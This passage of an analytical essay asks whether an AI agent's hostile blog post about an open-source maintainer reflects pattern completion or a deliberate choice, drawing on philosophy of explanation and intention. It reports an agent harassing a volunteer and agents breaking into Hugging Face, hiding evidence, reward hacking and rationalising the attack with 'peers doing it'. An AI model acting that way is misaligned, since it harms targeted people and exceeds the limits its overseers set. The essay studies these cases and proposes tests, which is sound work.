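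The logs are also incomplete, because OpenClaw doesn't save the exact context that the model received at each step. Researchers can only approximate it from the transcript and the files, and even with a perfect copy, the model might write something different if they ran it again. So although the logs could show who gave which instruction and when, researchers couldn't tell from the logs alone which part of the context led the model to write what it did.

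The agent's transcripts may no longer exist. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and its server. Deleting a session in OpenClaw only renames the transcript, but deleting the whole machine would normally delete the transcripts too. Unless the operator kept a copy, the best remaining evidence may be with the companies that supplied the models. They may have kept the requests they received, but the operator had deliberately spread these across several providers.

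## When pattern completion explains an output and when it only redescribes it

If the operator had kept every transcript, investigators could say who typed what and when, but that would not settle the argument from Hacker News. One reader could still say that the model had continued the text in a likely way, and another that the agent had decided to attack. Whether either statement explains the post depends on what an explanation is supposed to do.

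### What an explanation has to do

"Why did the agent attack Shambaugh?" can be two different questions. One is why it attacked him and not another maintainer, and the answer is that he closed the request. The other is why it attacked him instead of thanking him for his time. His closing the request doesn't answer that, because a thank-you note would have been a response to the same event.

In philosophy, a contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" and has to name something that made the difference between the two outcomes. The post probably went onto the web instead of staying in a drafts folder because there was a working blog and no approval step, but neither fact helps explain why the post was hostile.

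The philosopher of science James Woodward defines causes by what would happen if somebody changed them, an approach called interventionism. As Millière and Buckner (2024) summarise it in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible change to X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else stays fixed. A falling barometer reading predicts a storm but doesn't cause it, because pushing the needle down wouldn't bring rain.

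So anyone who can explain the post should be able to say what the agent would have written after a gentler rejection or with a milder soul document. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) call such questions "what-if-things-were-different" questions in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

The answer also has to be at the right level of detail. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which you can describe a system that processes information. With a cash register, you can describe what it computes and why (the total, so that the customer pays for everything), the procedure (adding digit by digit and carrying), or the machinery (gears in an old one, chips in a new one). A customer who asks why the bill is so high wants to hear about the prices, and an accurate account of the voltages would be useless.

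### When a high-level description is true

Descriptions at a higher level leave things out, so there has to be some way to tell a good one from a label that somebody has stuck on the system. Geiger and colleagues propose a test. Call the detailed system L and the simpler description H. The description is accurate if, for every change i in some agreed set,

τ(Run(L after change i)) = Run(H after change ω(i))

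Here τ translates states of the detailed system into the terms of the description, and ω translates changes to that system. You should get the same answer whether you change the detailed system and then translate the resulting state, or translate the change and work out its effect from the description.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small circuit with four switches, each set to 0 or 1. One gate outputs 1 if the first two switches match, another does the same for the last two, and a final gate outputs 1 if those two results match. The final output is 1 exactly when an even number of switches are set to 1, so someone who thought the circuit counted them would predict every output correctly.

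They would still be wrong about how it works. With all four switches off, both pairs match and the output is 1. If an engineer forces the gate for the last pair to 0, the output changes to 0. Only the person who described the circuit as comparing pairs could have predicted this, because the counting description doesn't include that gate.

The two explanations of the take-down may likewise predict the same published output but differ on the steps that lead to it. Revealing those steps would take an intervention like the experiment that replaced "Texas" with "California" inside Claude.

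But the test depends on a sensible translation. Geiger and colleagues warn that lax translation rules let people find too many representations in a system. If researchers labelled a pattern of activations "resentment", they would have to show that changing it had the effects expected from a change in resentment.

### What set it off and what made it possible

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished the event that triggers an act from whatever shaped the disposition to respond that way. A doorbell rings because a visitor pressed the button, but the button rings a bell instead of switching on a light because an electrician wired it that way years ago.

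The rejection presumably triggered the take-down. Training and the soul document shaped how the agent responded to rejection, so they help explain why it attacked where another agent might have asked a question.

Some of the disagreement over the post comes from confusing the trigger with the wiring. The operator wondered why the agent had "decided based on your PR comment" to attack, which concerns the trigger. The Hacker News commenter who blamed the most common style was talking about the wiring, so they could both be right.

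### A description that fits every output

The agent was predicting the next token when it wrote the take-down, but also when it wrote the apology, the cheerful post about the failed replacement, and every polite message it sent. So next-token prediction can't explain why the agent wrote one of these rather than another, just as the presence of oxygen can't explain why one house burned down and the house next door didn't.

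Next-token prediction also fails Woodward's test as an explanation. To see what difference it made, you would have to remove it and leave everything else alone, but then no agent would be left to write a friendlier post.

Millière and Buckner call this mistake the redescription fallacy. People commit it when they describe what a model does as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication and think they have settled a question about causes. In principle, someone could write the whole network as one mathematical function. The function would be correct in every detail but useless for explaining what the model did in a particular situation.

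*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) illustrates the problem with two imaginary models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, which alone doesn't clearly explain why the baseball model can say who pitched well in the 1970s but can't give useful advice on whisking eggs.

The example is good, but it is weaker evidence against the pattern-completion account than they suggest. The obvious reason for the difference is that the models learned from different texts, and a supporter of the account would say the same. The example does show that the explanation has to include those texts.

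They also ask why someone who calls a model "just" a next-token predictor shouldn't go further and call it just a number cruncher. They answer that developers adjusted the numbers until the predictions were good, which made prediction the system's function. But developers then adjust the system again until it answers questions well, so by the same reasoning it is now a question answerer. They compare the model to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker started improving it as a toy. By contrast, they think WD-40 is still a water displacer, because its use as a lubricant never led the maker to change the formula.

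This is a reasonable way to decide what a thing is for, but it explains little about the take-down. Presumably nobody adjusted the model to insult volunteers. Even if its function is to help with code, we would still have to ask why it wrote the take-down.

Their comparison with biology is more useful here. Supporters of the "gene's-eye view" treat evolution as competition between genes. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that genes also have to work together in a genome and that organisms develop in an environment, so a biologist who looks only at genes will miss both. Similarly, token-by-token generation describes how a paragraph is assembled, but explaining why the paragraph makes accusations requires facts about larger units, such as the kind of document it belongs to.

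Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that if predicting the next item showed that a system wasn't really thinking, then people wouldn't be thinking either. He draws on a theory called predictive coding, which holds that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. Alexander admits that the parallel isn't exact, and a sceptic can reject predictive coding. But his argument requires only that a label such as "pattern completion", which might apply to both humans and chatbots, can't be what distinguishes them.

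One of his examples, a monk who swears celibacy despite having a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction, fits the take-down well. Even when we know exactly what a process selected for, we may not be able to predict what its product will do in circumstances far from those that shaped it.

"The agent decided to attack" can be just as empty. If the attack is the only evidence of a decision, the statement only redescribes the attack, like the candidate doctor in a Molière play who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to put people to sleep. To explain the attack, a supporter of the choice account has to say what goal the agent had and how it would have acted with a different one.

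### The best case for saying it anyway

Some people who describe models as next-token predictors aren't trying to explain any particular output. Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote, calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about language models. He finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough for models to solve reasoning problems they have never seen, and he doesn't mean to belittle them.

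Describing an output as pattern completion is most useful as a warning about evidence. When a colleague writes "I crossed a line", we infer that they feel some regret, because regret is usually what leads people to write such sentences. A language model learned to write it by training on a huge number of texts that include apologies. A system trained like that would produce a fitting apology whether or not anything inside it resembled regret. The apology is therefore poor evidence of regret, and "it predicts the next token" is a quick way to say so.

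Used this way, the phrase explains why a sentence that reveals a lot about a person can reveal very little about a model. This also applies to the take-down, where readers who sensed wounded pride in the "little fiefdom" were using a rule that works well for human bloggers.

Emily Bender and colleagues went further in 2021 with the term "stochastic parrot". Grzankowski and colleagues summarise it as the claim that a model produces strings people can interpret but doesn't know what they mean, and they point out that this is a separate claim. A mechanism that predicts words might use their meanings to do it, and real parrots don't predict words at all. One can therefore accept the warning about evidence without deciding whether the model knows what its words mean.

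If a model's words are poor evidence that it thinks or feels, this only removes a reason to believe that it does, and people often overlook that limit. In *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?*, deBoer goes further and says we know that the agents on Moltbook neither think nor feel, because they are next-token predictors. That conclusion would need a theory of thinking that rules out such systems.

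deBoer does offer part of one, saying that human thought doesn't produce words one at a time with no idea how the sentence will end. The rhyme experiments make this a shaky place to draw the line, since Claude had often prepared the last word of a verse before writing the first.

The phrase can also lead people to overlook real danger. The danger from an agent depends on what its commands do, and Shambaugh's experience was no milder because the software sampled its output from a probability distribution. Yet Grzankowski and colleagues note that if everybody believed these systems were only next-token predictors, it would be hard to see how they could threaten anyone.

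### Versions that do explain

In the same essay, deBoer quotes the writer Sam Kriss, who says that anyone who asked a language model to describe life as a language model, for readers who are also language models, should expect something like Moltbook. This is much better than the general phrase because Kriss identifies a cause in the context that somebody could change. If the agents received no hint that they were AIs among AIs and still wrote about machine consciousness, Kriss would be wrong.

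Other specific versions of the pattern-completion account have come up already, and they are open to refutation in the same way.

| Claim | What it would explain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| In the training text, people in this situation usually attack | Why an attack and not a polite reply | Most rejected contributors in that text stay polite |
| The model learned about wronged machines from science fiction | Why the agent wrote of "AI contributor rights" | A model trained without such stories writes the same thing |
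| Raters liked punchy denials | Why "Not because" and not a plain complaint | The base model uses the figure just as often |

The claim about what people usually do might not satisfy Millière and Buckner, because they distinguish mechanisms from mere regularities, and a frequency in the training text is a regularity. But researchers can change the training text, and when Anthropic added stories about well-behaved AIs, the model's misconduct fell. The content of the text, which in Dretske's terms is part of the wiring, therefore passes Woodward's test even though the mechanism is unknown.

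Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi offer a richer version in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*. They draw on Milman Parry and Albert Lord, who recorded illiterate singers in Yugoslavia in the 1930s. The singers could perform epics lasting many hours without having memorised them. They recombined stock characters, formulas and situations as they went, so every performance was different. Farrell and Shalizi think language models similarly recombine almost everything that people have written down, and that an agent acts out its story.

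Comparing a language model to a storybook that contains nearly everything fits the take-down, which was a new text with a familiar plot involving a craftsman, a jealous gatekeeper and an appeal to the public. But that storybook also contains gracious losers, so the comparison would have fit a gracious reply equally well. It explains the take-down only when someone identifies the role and what in the context prompted it.

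In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026) make a claim that would be easier to disprove if it were false. They call language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever story the context has started. On their view, when a plan goes badly wrong, a model can't step back and ask whether the plan makes sense, as people do. An agent whose code had been rejected would continue the quarrel without considering whether a blog post was a silly response.

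MJ Rathbun did press on for a while and then apologised. Archer could answer that the criticism started a new plot, and the apology's borrowed phrases give this some support. But if every change of course counts as a new plot, no behaviour could show that a model had reconsidered. Archer and Suhendra would need to say in advance what behaviour would count as real reconsideration. One candidate is an agent dropping a hopeless task without anyone prompting it.

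### Putting odds on the accounts

Some Hacker News commenters rightly asked which view would have predicted the attack, but nobody had written down any odds. If they had, the comparison would work as follows.

Suppose an agent's code has just been rejected, and it can attack, reply politely or stay silent. Ann has no view about agents and gives each outcome one third. Ben has a theory, and it leads him to give an attack 60%, a polite reply 30% and silence 10%. The agent attacks. To compare the forecasts, divide the probability that Ben gave to what happened by the probability that Ann gave to it:

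0.60 ÷ 0.333 ≈ 1.8

The likelihood ratio favors Ben's theory over Ann's ignorance by 1.8 to 1. If you had thought the two equally credible beforehand, you would now give Ben's theory a probability of about 64%.

| What the agent does | Ann | Ben | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 33% | 60% | 1.8 to 1 for Ben |
| Replies politely | 33% | 30% | 1.1 to 1 for Ann |
| Stays silent | 33% | 10% | 3.3 to 1 for Ann |

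Even if Ben had been certain of an attack, he could have beaten Ann by only 3 to 1, because she had given it a probability of one third. A single incident with three possible outcomes can't support a theory very strongly, however shocking it is. Correctly forecasting details, such as the accusation of insecurity, would support Ben's theory more strongly, since Ann would have to spread her probability over many more possibilities.

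He would also do better with more cases. The ratios multiply if the cases are independent. If ten agents get rejections and six attack, three reply politely and one stays silent, Ben wins by about 7 to 1. If only two attack, six reply politely and two stay silent, Ann, who knows nothing, wins by about 6 to 1.

The statement that models predict tokens is compatible with all three outcomes and favours none of them, so somebody who says only that can offer no better forecast than Ann's even split. After the attack, they may feel that they knew it all along, because what the agent wrote was a likely sequence of tokens, but they would have felt the same about a polite reply.

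People on the other side can make this mistake too. Rao criticises the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz for treating the Hugging Face incident as confirmation of long-standing theories about dangerous AI. The agents' correct reasoning about their test counted as sophisticated, but their wrong reasoning could count too, on the grounds that a well-designed test would have worked the way they thought. The incident doesn't test a theory if either result is taken as support for it.

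An account can win such a contest without being a good explanation. A barometer would forecast storms better than Ann, but it doesn't explain them. Ben might have got his 60% by imagining how an offended programmer would behave, which could work very well even if nothing in the network resembled taking offence. To explain the output, he also has to be right about what happens when somebody changes the conditions.

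### The argument over Patel's essay

OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and in late summer 2026 the incident set off a public argument over these two kinds of explanation. OpenAI published one long report on it, and the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published a second. On August 29, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story for a general audience in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026).

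Patel described three secret AI civilizations, each rising from the ruins of the one before. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, lists other language in the essay, including frustration that the agents "felt", shutdowns as a form of "death", and "brave comrades" who sacrificed themselves. The word "civilizations" had not appeared in either report.

Some of the critics' objections explain more than others. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that agents follow their code as water runs down a slope. This only redescribes what the agents did, because the agents that refused to take part were running the same sort of code. To explain why a river flows through Vienna, you have to describe the land as well as gravity. Similarly, to explain why some agents took part and others refused, you have to describe what differed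 between them.

Seth's other objections don't depend on that comparison. In Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, he worries that such language distracts from OpenAI's lax precautions and could lead people to think the agents are conscious and deserve rights. Both claims are about how the words affect readers, and they could be true whatever caused the attack.

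The economist Christian Catalini offered a real explanation. He said that the agents were solving the problem "we repeatedly benchmaxxed them on", meaning that developers had repeatedly trained them to score well on tests. He blamed this on competition between laboratories, which rewards better models and penalises anything that slows development. This is a claim about how training shaped the agents, and a laboratory could test it by training a copy of the model with less pressure to score well and putting it in a safe simulation of the same situation.

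Patel gives a similar explanation in his own essay, writing that OpenAI was training the model to collaborate with other agents and to be highly persistent, and that it sometimes accidentally gave the model impossible tasks. Olson reports that OpenAI's investigation also pointed to extreme persistence, along with reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend). So Patel and Catalini disagree much less about the causes than about the vocabulary.

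### Can you take the human words out?

Notes from the Circus' *Depth, Not Kind* argues that you can remove the agency from the verbs without changing anything else in the story, which then consists of a test, a score and systems built to optimise for scores. But the essay's own retelling includes models that "decided" another company's information would help and a team of agents that "tried to hide the evidence". Catalini's agents are "solving" something. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* says the agents were merely optimising their token budget "in service of the goal", but this still attributes a goal to them.

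Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with his research, told Axios that it is extremely hard to discuss the incident without such language. Patel wrote in an addendum to his essay that the behaviour is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

He seems to be right about one part of the incident. Many of the agents worked hard to make their histories look legitimate, which the real scoring program didn't require. "They were climbing towards a score" can't explain this work, because it didn't raise the score. An explanation has to include the agents' false picture of how the scoring worked. It also implies that much of the work should have stopped if a credible message had told the agents that nobody would check their histories.

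The prediction depends on the false picture, and it stays the same whether you call that picture a belief or use a more cautious word. But you could delete "brave comrades" without changing any prediction.

Mint's columnist makes the opposite mistake, writing that the agents didn't even pause before doing something anyone with a conscience would have balked at. But at least one agent had recognised that the attack was unauthorised and held back until another agent's message seemed to permit it. If you are certain that the agents were only optimising, you may not look for hesitation.

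### Do human-like descriptions predict better?

In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke defends Patel's approach on practical grounds. He thinks treating agents as broadly human-like predicts their behaviour much better, though he grants that both kinds of explanation are consistent with the facts. He lists four examples: agents gave up their own chances for the group, they worked on tasks that benefited only others, they formed a hierarchy of planners and executors, and some of them argued or refused. He says that expecting human-like behaviour accounts for all four, whereas someone who thinks of agents as ordinary programs needs a new theory for each.

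He is surely right about the level of description. If you ask why the chess program Stockfish made a certain move, "it is trying to protect its king" is a better answer than "it is multiplying numbers". It also passes Woodward's test, because the program would probably play a different move if the king were not under threat. Goedecke notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of talking the intentional stance.

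His four examples are weak evidence because he chose them after the event. People sometimes sacrifice themselves and sometimes refuse to, so a believer in human-like agents could have claimed either result as support. The real test would have been to forecast the share of agents that joined the attack, which was about 700 of roughly 1,200, or 58%. Someone thinking of office workers might have forecast 5%, while someone thinking of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which about two thirds of participants gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks, might have forecast more than half. Both forecasts are consistent with "human-like" agents, and nobody had committed to either beforehand.

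Goedecke says the human-like side arguably predicted coordinated, self-sacrificing AI agents as early as 2009, while sceptics were still mocking the idea of working agents in April 2025. He concedes in a footnote that this is partly unfair, since someone can be wrong about how capable agents will become without being wrong about how human they are.

In another footnote, he writes that if you think a stochastic parrot trained on human writing would naturally act like a human, you have arrived at the human-like view without knowing it. This is also the conditional-frequency version of pattern completion, under which you would expect the agents to do what people in the training text do in such situations. Both views lead to the same prediction, so the incident can't favour one over the other. It only counts against people who expected agents to behave like ordinary software.

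Patel's remark about training suggests another competing explanation. If OpenAI was already training the model to collaborate, we would expect collaboration under any theory, so it is weak evidence for the human-like view.

### How a story outruns its evidence

Rao's complaint about Patel is more precise than a complaint about human language. Rao takes an example from James Thurber's story "The Secret Life of Walter Mitty", whose hero passes a hospital and imagines himself performing a heroic operation. The hospital is real and linking it to surgery is reasonable, but the rest of the daydream comes from the genre.

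Patel's story grows in the same way. Some agents left notes that later agents used, which resembles inheritance. But once readers connect inheritance with a civilization, they also expect loyalty, ambition and great leaders, and the notes are not evidence for any of those.

Rao thinks sceptics do this too when they see ordinary security failures and conclude that nothing unusual happened. But an ant colony is more than the chemical trails its ants follow. Rao holds that the agents clearly planned for themselves and organised themselves to some degree. The incident didn't show that they had invented a final goal of their own.

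To keep a story from growing unnoticed, Rao recommends separating four kinds of statement. Applied to the take-down, they look like this:

| Kind of statement | Example | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | The agent published a post naming Shambaugh after he closed its request | The public record |
| The agent's description of itself | It was a "counterattack" | The agent's report |
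| Interpretation of function | It looked up his past changes in order to accuse him of double standards | The order of events, and ideally an experiment |
| Interpretation of experience | It felt insulted | Nothing in the record |

Most of the disagreement about MJ Rathbun concerns the third row, but people on both sides tend to argue about the fourth. Someone can believe that the agent searched for material to use against someone and also that it felt nothing.

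Rao would settle disputes about function by finding situations where the rival accounts predict different results. Developers could describe the other agents as competitors, or let agents share facts without any social vocabulary, and then count how often the agents help one another. Developers could also fix the security mistakes and give a new group of agents a safe place to exchange messages. If the new group also organised itself, poor security could explain how the first group got out but not why its members worked together.

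A similar experiment would test whether the model picked up its cooperation from human writing or from OpenAI's collaboration training. Researchers would run a model without that training in ten separate groups. Suppose that supporters of the human-writing explanation expect half the groups to cooperate, and supporters of the training explanation expect one in ten. If four of the ten groups cooperated, the result would favour the human-writing explanation by about 18 to 1.

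## What a deliberate choice would require

The choice account depends on the word "decided", but few people who used it about MJ Rathbun said what they meant. Philosophers have explained deciding in several ways, mostly with humans in mind, and their explanations separate questions that people arguing on Hacker News treated as one.

### When "why?" has an answer

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe called an act intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Someone tapping the table who replies "I didn't know I was" has rejected the question, so the tapping was not intentional. Someone who replies "No particular reason" has accepted the question, even though the answer is a poor one.

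The same act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Anscombe's example is a man pumping poisoned water into a house, who is at once moving his arm, filling the tank and poisoning the household. If he doesn't know about the poison, he fills the tank intentionally but doesn't intentionally poison anyone. Similarly, MJ Rathbun ran a command, published a post, damaged a volunteer's reputation and embarrassed its operator. Nobody thinks it intended to embarrass its operator, so we can only answer whether the act was deliberate once we know which description is meant.

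Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person's reason for an act is a cause of it. A reason combines a desire with a belief that the act will help satisfy it. A woman may want to support a hospital and to pay less tax, and a donation would do both. If only her desire to pay less tax caused her to donate, supporting the hospital wasn't her reason, however sincerely she cares about it. The choice account is therefore a causal claim, which an experiment could show to be false.

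Davidson later saw that a want and a belief can cause an act without making it deliberate. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would do it, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man on purpose. Similarly, a goal of getting the code accepted might have activated an anger-like pattern in the agent after the rejection, and that pattern might have produced the attack. The goal would then be a cause of the attack, but the attack would not be an attempt to achieve the goal.

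Michael Bratman (1987) thought that an intention also involves a commitment. Once you have decided to spend Friday in Boston, you look up trains, turn down lunch in New York, and don't reconsider every hour. The agent may have searched Shambaugh's past changes for a way to carry out an attack it had already decided on, or the search may have come first and led to the attack. The label "Research the target" doesn't show which came first, because the agent wrote it afterwards.

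Daniel Dennett argued that we can predict a thing's behaviour from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. He called the last method the intentional stance. He held that if this method predicts a system's behaviour reliably and across many situations, the system really does have beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. Goedecke presents the stance as treating a system "as if" it had intentions, which is a weaker claim than Dennett's.

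### Four things that "decided" can mean

These theories set different standards, and everyday talk of choice adds one more.

| Sense | What it takes | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed behaviour | What the system does depends on the value of the result | A rat presses a lever for sugar |
| Acting for a reason | A want and a belief cause the act, in the right way | A driver brakes to avoid a cyclist |
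| Weighing alternatives | The system compares options, and the comparison settles what it does | A shopper picks one of two coats |
| Accountable choice | The chooser can understand what it did and answer for it | An adult signs a contract |

Meeting one of these requirements doesn't guarantee meeting another. The driver acts for a reason without comparing options, and a chess program compares millions of positions but has no obligation to explain its moves. Many people would add consciousness to the last row, but accountability doesn't require consciousness, or follow from it. A company can sign contracts and pay damages although nobody supposes that it feels anything, while a toddler is conscious but doesn't have to pay damages.

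In the early 1980s, psychologists worked out how to tell whether a rat is pursuing a goal or acting from habit. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets. Back at the lever, which now delivered nothing, those rats pressed less than the others. They had never experienced pressing followed by illness, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the pellets. Adams found that rats trained for much longer didn't press less after the illness, even though they no longer wanted the pellets.

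### The case against any intention

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, argue that a language model "has no will or intent of its own". It writes only when somebody prompts it, and that person supplies the purpose. They argue this even though their paper defends models against the charge that they can't understand language.

The part about prompting is out of date, because OpenClaw's timers can start a run without anyone at the keyboard. A person installed the timers, but people's actions have outside triggers too. Sahlgren and Carlsson also accept that a chatbot with a plan for booking a restaurant table could act "according to its own intents". If a booking program qualifies, so does an agent that finds bugs. Having "intent" in this sense is therefore weak evidence of deliberate choice.

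In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan made a more useful distinction, between the bare model and a system built around it. He thought it at least makes sense to ask whether a whole system has beliefs, but denied that a simple question-answering system has them in the proper sense, partly because it doesn't inhabit the world its users share. An OpenClaw agent such as MJ Rathbun has a little more contact with that world. When its first replacement failed the project's checks, MJ Rathbun read the errors and tried something narrower. This shows some responsiveness to evidence, though only about code.

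Kara Williams and Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of EPIC, an American privacy group, allow no such gradations. In *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone* (2026), they state that generative AI cannot "feel, understand, or intend anything" because it only calculates which words are statistically plausible. They infer the absence of intention from the form of the output, but that inference fails because, as explained earlier, a good predictor may need to keep track of goals. They are more convincing about self-explanation. When X briefly suspended the account of the chatbot Grok, Grok gave different users inconsistent explanations. This shows that a model's stated reasons can be worthless, though the model may still have other reasons.

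Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* defines agency more strictly, as the capacity to originate one's own goals. Its proposed test is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. On this view, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were obedient, because they did it to complete the tasks OpenAI had set.

But a minority of those agents did refuse, calling the break-in unethical and outside the scope of their task. Staying within scope is obedience to a different instruction, but refusing on ethical grounds seems to meet the test, unless values learned through training don't count as the system's own. Excluding them would be awkward, because people get most of their values from upbringing.

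The definition is also too demanding for the take-down. An employee who works towards someone else's goals all day still chooses how to pursue them. MJ Rathbun's operator assigned it the job of fixing bugs and says that nobody assigned the attack. The agent could therefore have chosen the attack as a means, even though its goal came from the operator.

### Useful talk, characters and real beliefs

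Goedecke doesn't require an agent to have anything inside it that could properly be called a want. People say that Amazon "wants" something even when no employee does, and that Hamlet wants justice even though he is only words on a page. On this view, "it decided to attack" should be judged only by whether thinking that way helps you predict what happens next.

The Hamlet example also illustrates role-play accounts, on which the character MJ Rathbun could have had aims while the network producing it had none. This matters because the operator switched between models. If the aims belonged to a character specified by the soul document and the saved notes, they could have survived the switch, and a second model could have continued a quarrel that the first began. But if they belonged to a model, they should have changed when the operator switched models.

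Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make a careful argument for crediting the system itself with beliefs and desires. They hold that these require both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act, and they think the evidence for such representations is strong.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. Probes could predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited those activations, the model's moves changed to fit the edited board. A model trained only on games that began with three of the four possible first moves played games that began with the fourth equally well, so it did not need to have seen similar games.

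Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence on action inconclusive. Their test is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that promoting a goal is the best explanation of them, and they find the behaviour of models in games only suggestive. So the model could have drawn on something like a belief that Shambaugh had closed the request when it wrote the take-down, and still have had no desire that the belief served. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have since examined what ChatGPT wants, using interpretationism, the theory that a system's beliefs and desires are the ones that make best sense of its behaviour.

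Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue for the "Whole Hog Thesis", quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), on which ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans". They start from plain descriptions of what ChatGPT does, such as answering questions, and apply the usual connections between mental capacities, on which answering requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and acting requires intention.

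For MJ Rathbun, the argument would start from the claim that it replied to a rejection and conclude that it intended to. The connections between these steps are plausible for people. But a sceptic will question the first step, because replying in the full sense may already involve an intention, and in a weaker sense an automatic out-of-office message is also a reply. Cappelen and Dever are right that we shouldn't assume every mind has to resemble ours, but that makes it harder to be sure that the connections between human capacities also hold in a machine.

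### Learning from consequences

Patrick Butlin takes a middle position in his work on reinforcement learning. He argues that systems which learn from the consequences of their own outputs meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Systems that also use a model of their environment to choose actions by their predicted results can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons.

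This matches the two kinds of rat. Reward can make a response habitual, so that it occurs whether or not it still gets anything, or the system can work out what the response will achieve. Pretraining gives a language model neither kind of experience, because the model learns from text about what happened to others. Training on task success does reward a model for its own results. If that training left the agent with a habit of pushing past obstacles, the take-down was habitual, like the overtrained rat's response.

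People can be too quick to infer a goal from striking behavior. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Admirers took this for a new compound noun, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. When Herbert Terrace reviewed videotapes of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of the signs followed the trainers' prompts and often copied them.

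Summerfield and colleagues find the same faults in both fields: too much attribution of human traits, too much reliance on anecdote, and too little theory. The take-down is one such anecdote. It is a single event, people picked it out because it was startling, and there is no record of the prompts that came before it. The comparison gives sceptics less support than they might like, though. The ape studies' claims about grammar held up badly, and Terrace's videotapes changed the standard of evidence, but nobody concluded that chimpanzees don't pursue goals.

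### Tests that nobody ran on the take-down

If the agent attacked Shambaugh to get its code accepted, the attack should depend on whether it could work, what its downsides would be, and what other options the agent had. Unrelated details shouldn't matter. Researchers can test these predictions by varying the details of a reconstructed context and running each version a few hundred times.

| What researchers change | What should happen if the attack was a means to get the code accepted |
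|---|---|
| Goal: another maintainer has already added the same speedup | Attacks nearly stop, because nothing is left to gain |
| Cost: the project bans any account that insults a maintainer | Attacks become much rarer |
| Alternatives: the project has an appeal process that often succeeds | The agent appeals |
| Wording: the same rejection in other words, or on another day | No change |

The first row applies the rats' test to the agent. If the agent kept attacking after its code had been accepted, it wasn't attacking to get the code accepted. It might still have had another goal, such as defending AI contributors, and a supporter of the choice account should name that goal before the runs begin. That goal would need its own row, perhaps one in which the code was rejected for reasons unrelated to AI.

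Two hundred runs per version would be enough to detect differences of a useful size. If the attack rate fell from 40% to 25% when the ban was added, the gap would be about three times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The wording test is the hardest to pass. Changing a name made Claude Sonnet 4 more likely to sabotage cancer research, although the name gave it no reason to do so. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference in the coin-flip test persisted through many rewordings. So stability varies between behaviours, even within one family of models.

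People fail this test too. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of participants chose the safe option when a question about a disease described the outcomes as lives saved, but only 22% did when it described the same outcomes as deaths. Nobody says that those people made no choice. A fair test would therefore give people the same reworded rejections and compare how much their responses and the model's vary, instead of requiring the model to be perfectly consistent.

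The Hugging Face incident provides some unplanned evidence about alternatives. Eryk Salvaggio reports in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. By those figures, the agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one of the others. (Social Europe puts the impossible tasks at 30% to 40% of the total, which would lower the ratio to between 20 and 31.) The agents mostly colluded where honest work had no prospect of success, as you would expect if collusion was a way to finish the task. But nobody assigned the difficulty at random, and agents stuck on a hopeless task also kept going for longer, so they may have had more time to find the message board.

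One of those agents wrote out something like a deliberation. It noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It gave one reason against continuing, two in favour, and a verdict. Deleting one of the reasons, as in Rao's test, would show whether the verdict depended on it.

Nobody has run any of these tests for the post about Shambaugh. The public record offers a little evidence of a decision in the weakest sense, because the agent collected material, used it in the post and put the link where the maintainers would see it. No published text shows the agent weighing alternatives, such as an appeal, a question or silence, and rejecting them, although it might have done so in its private reasoning.

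### Could it be both?

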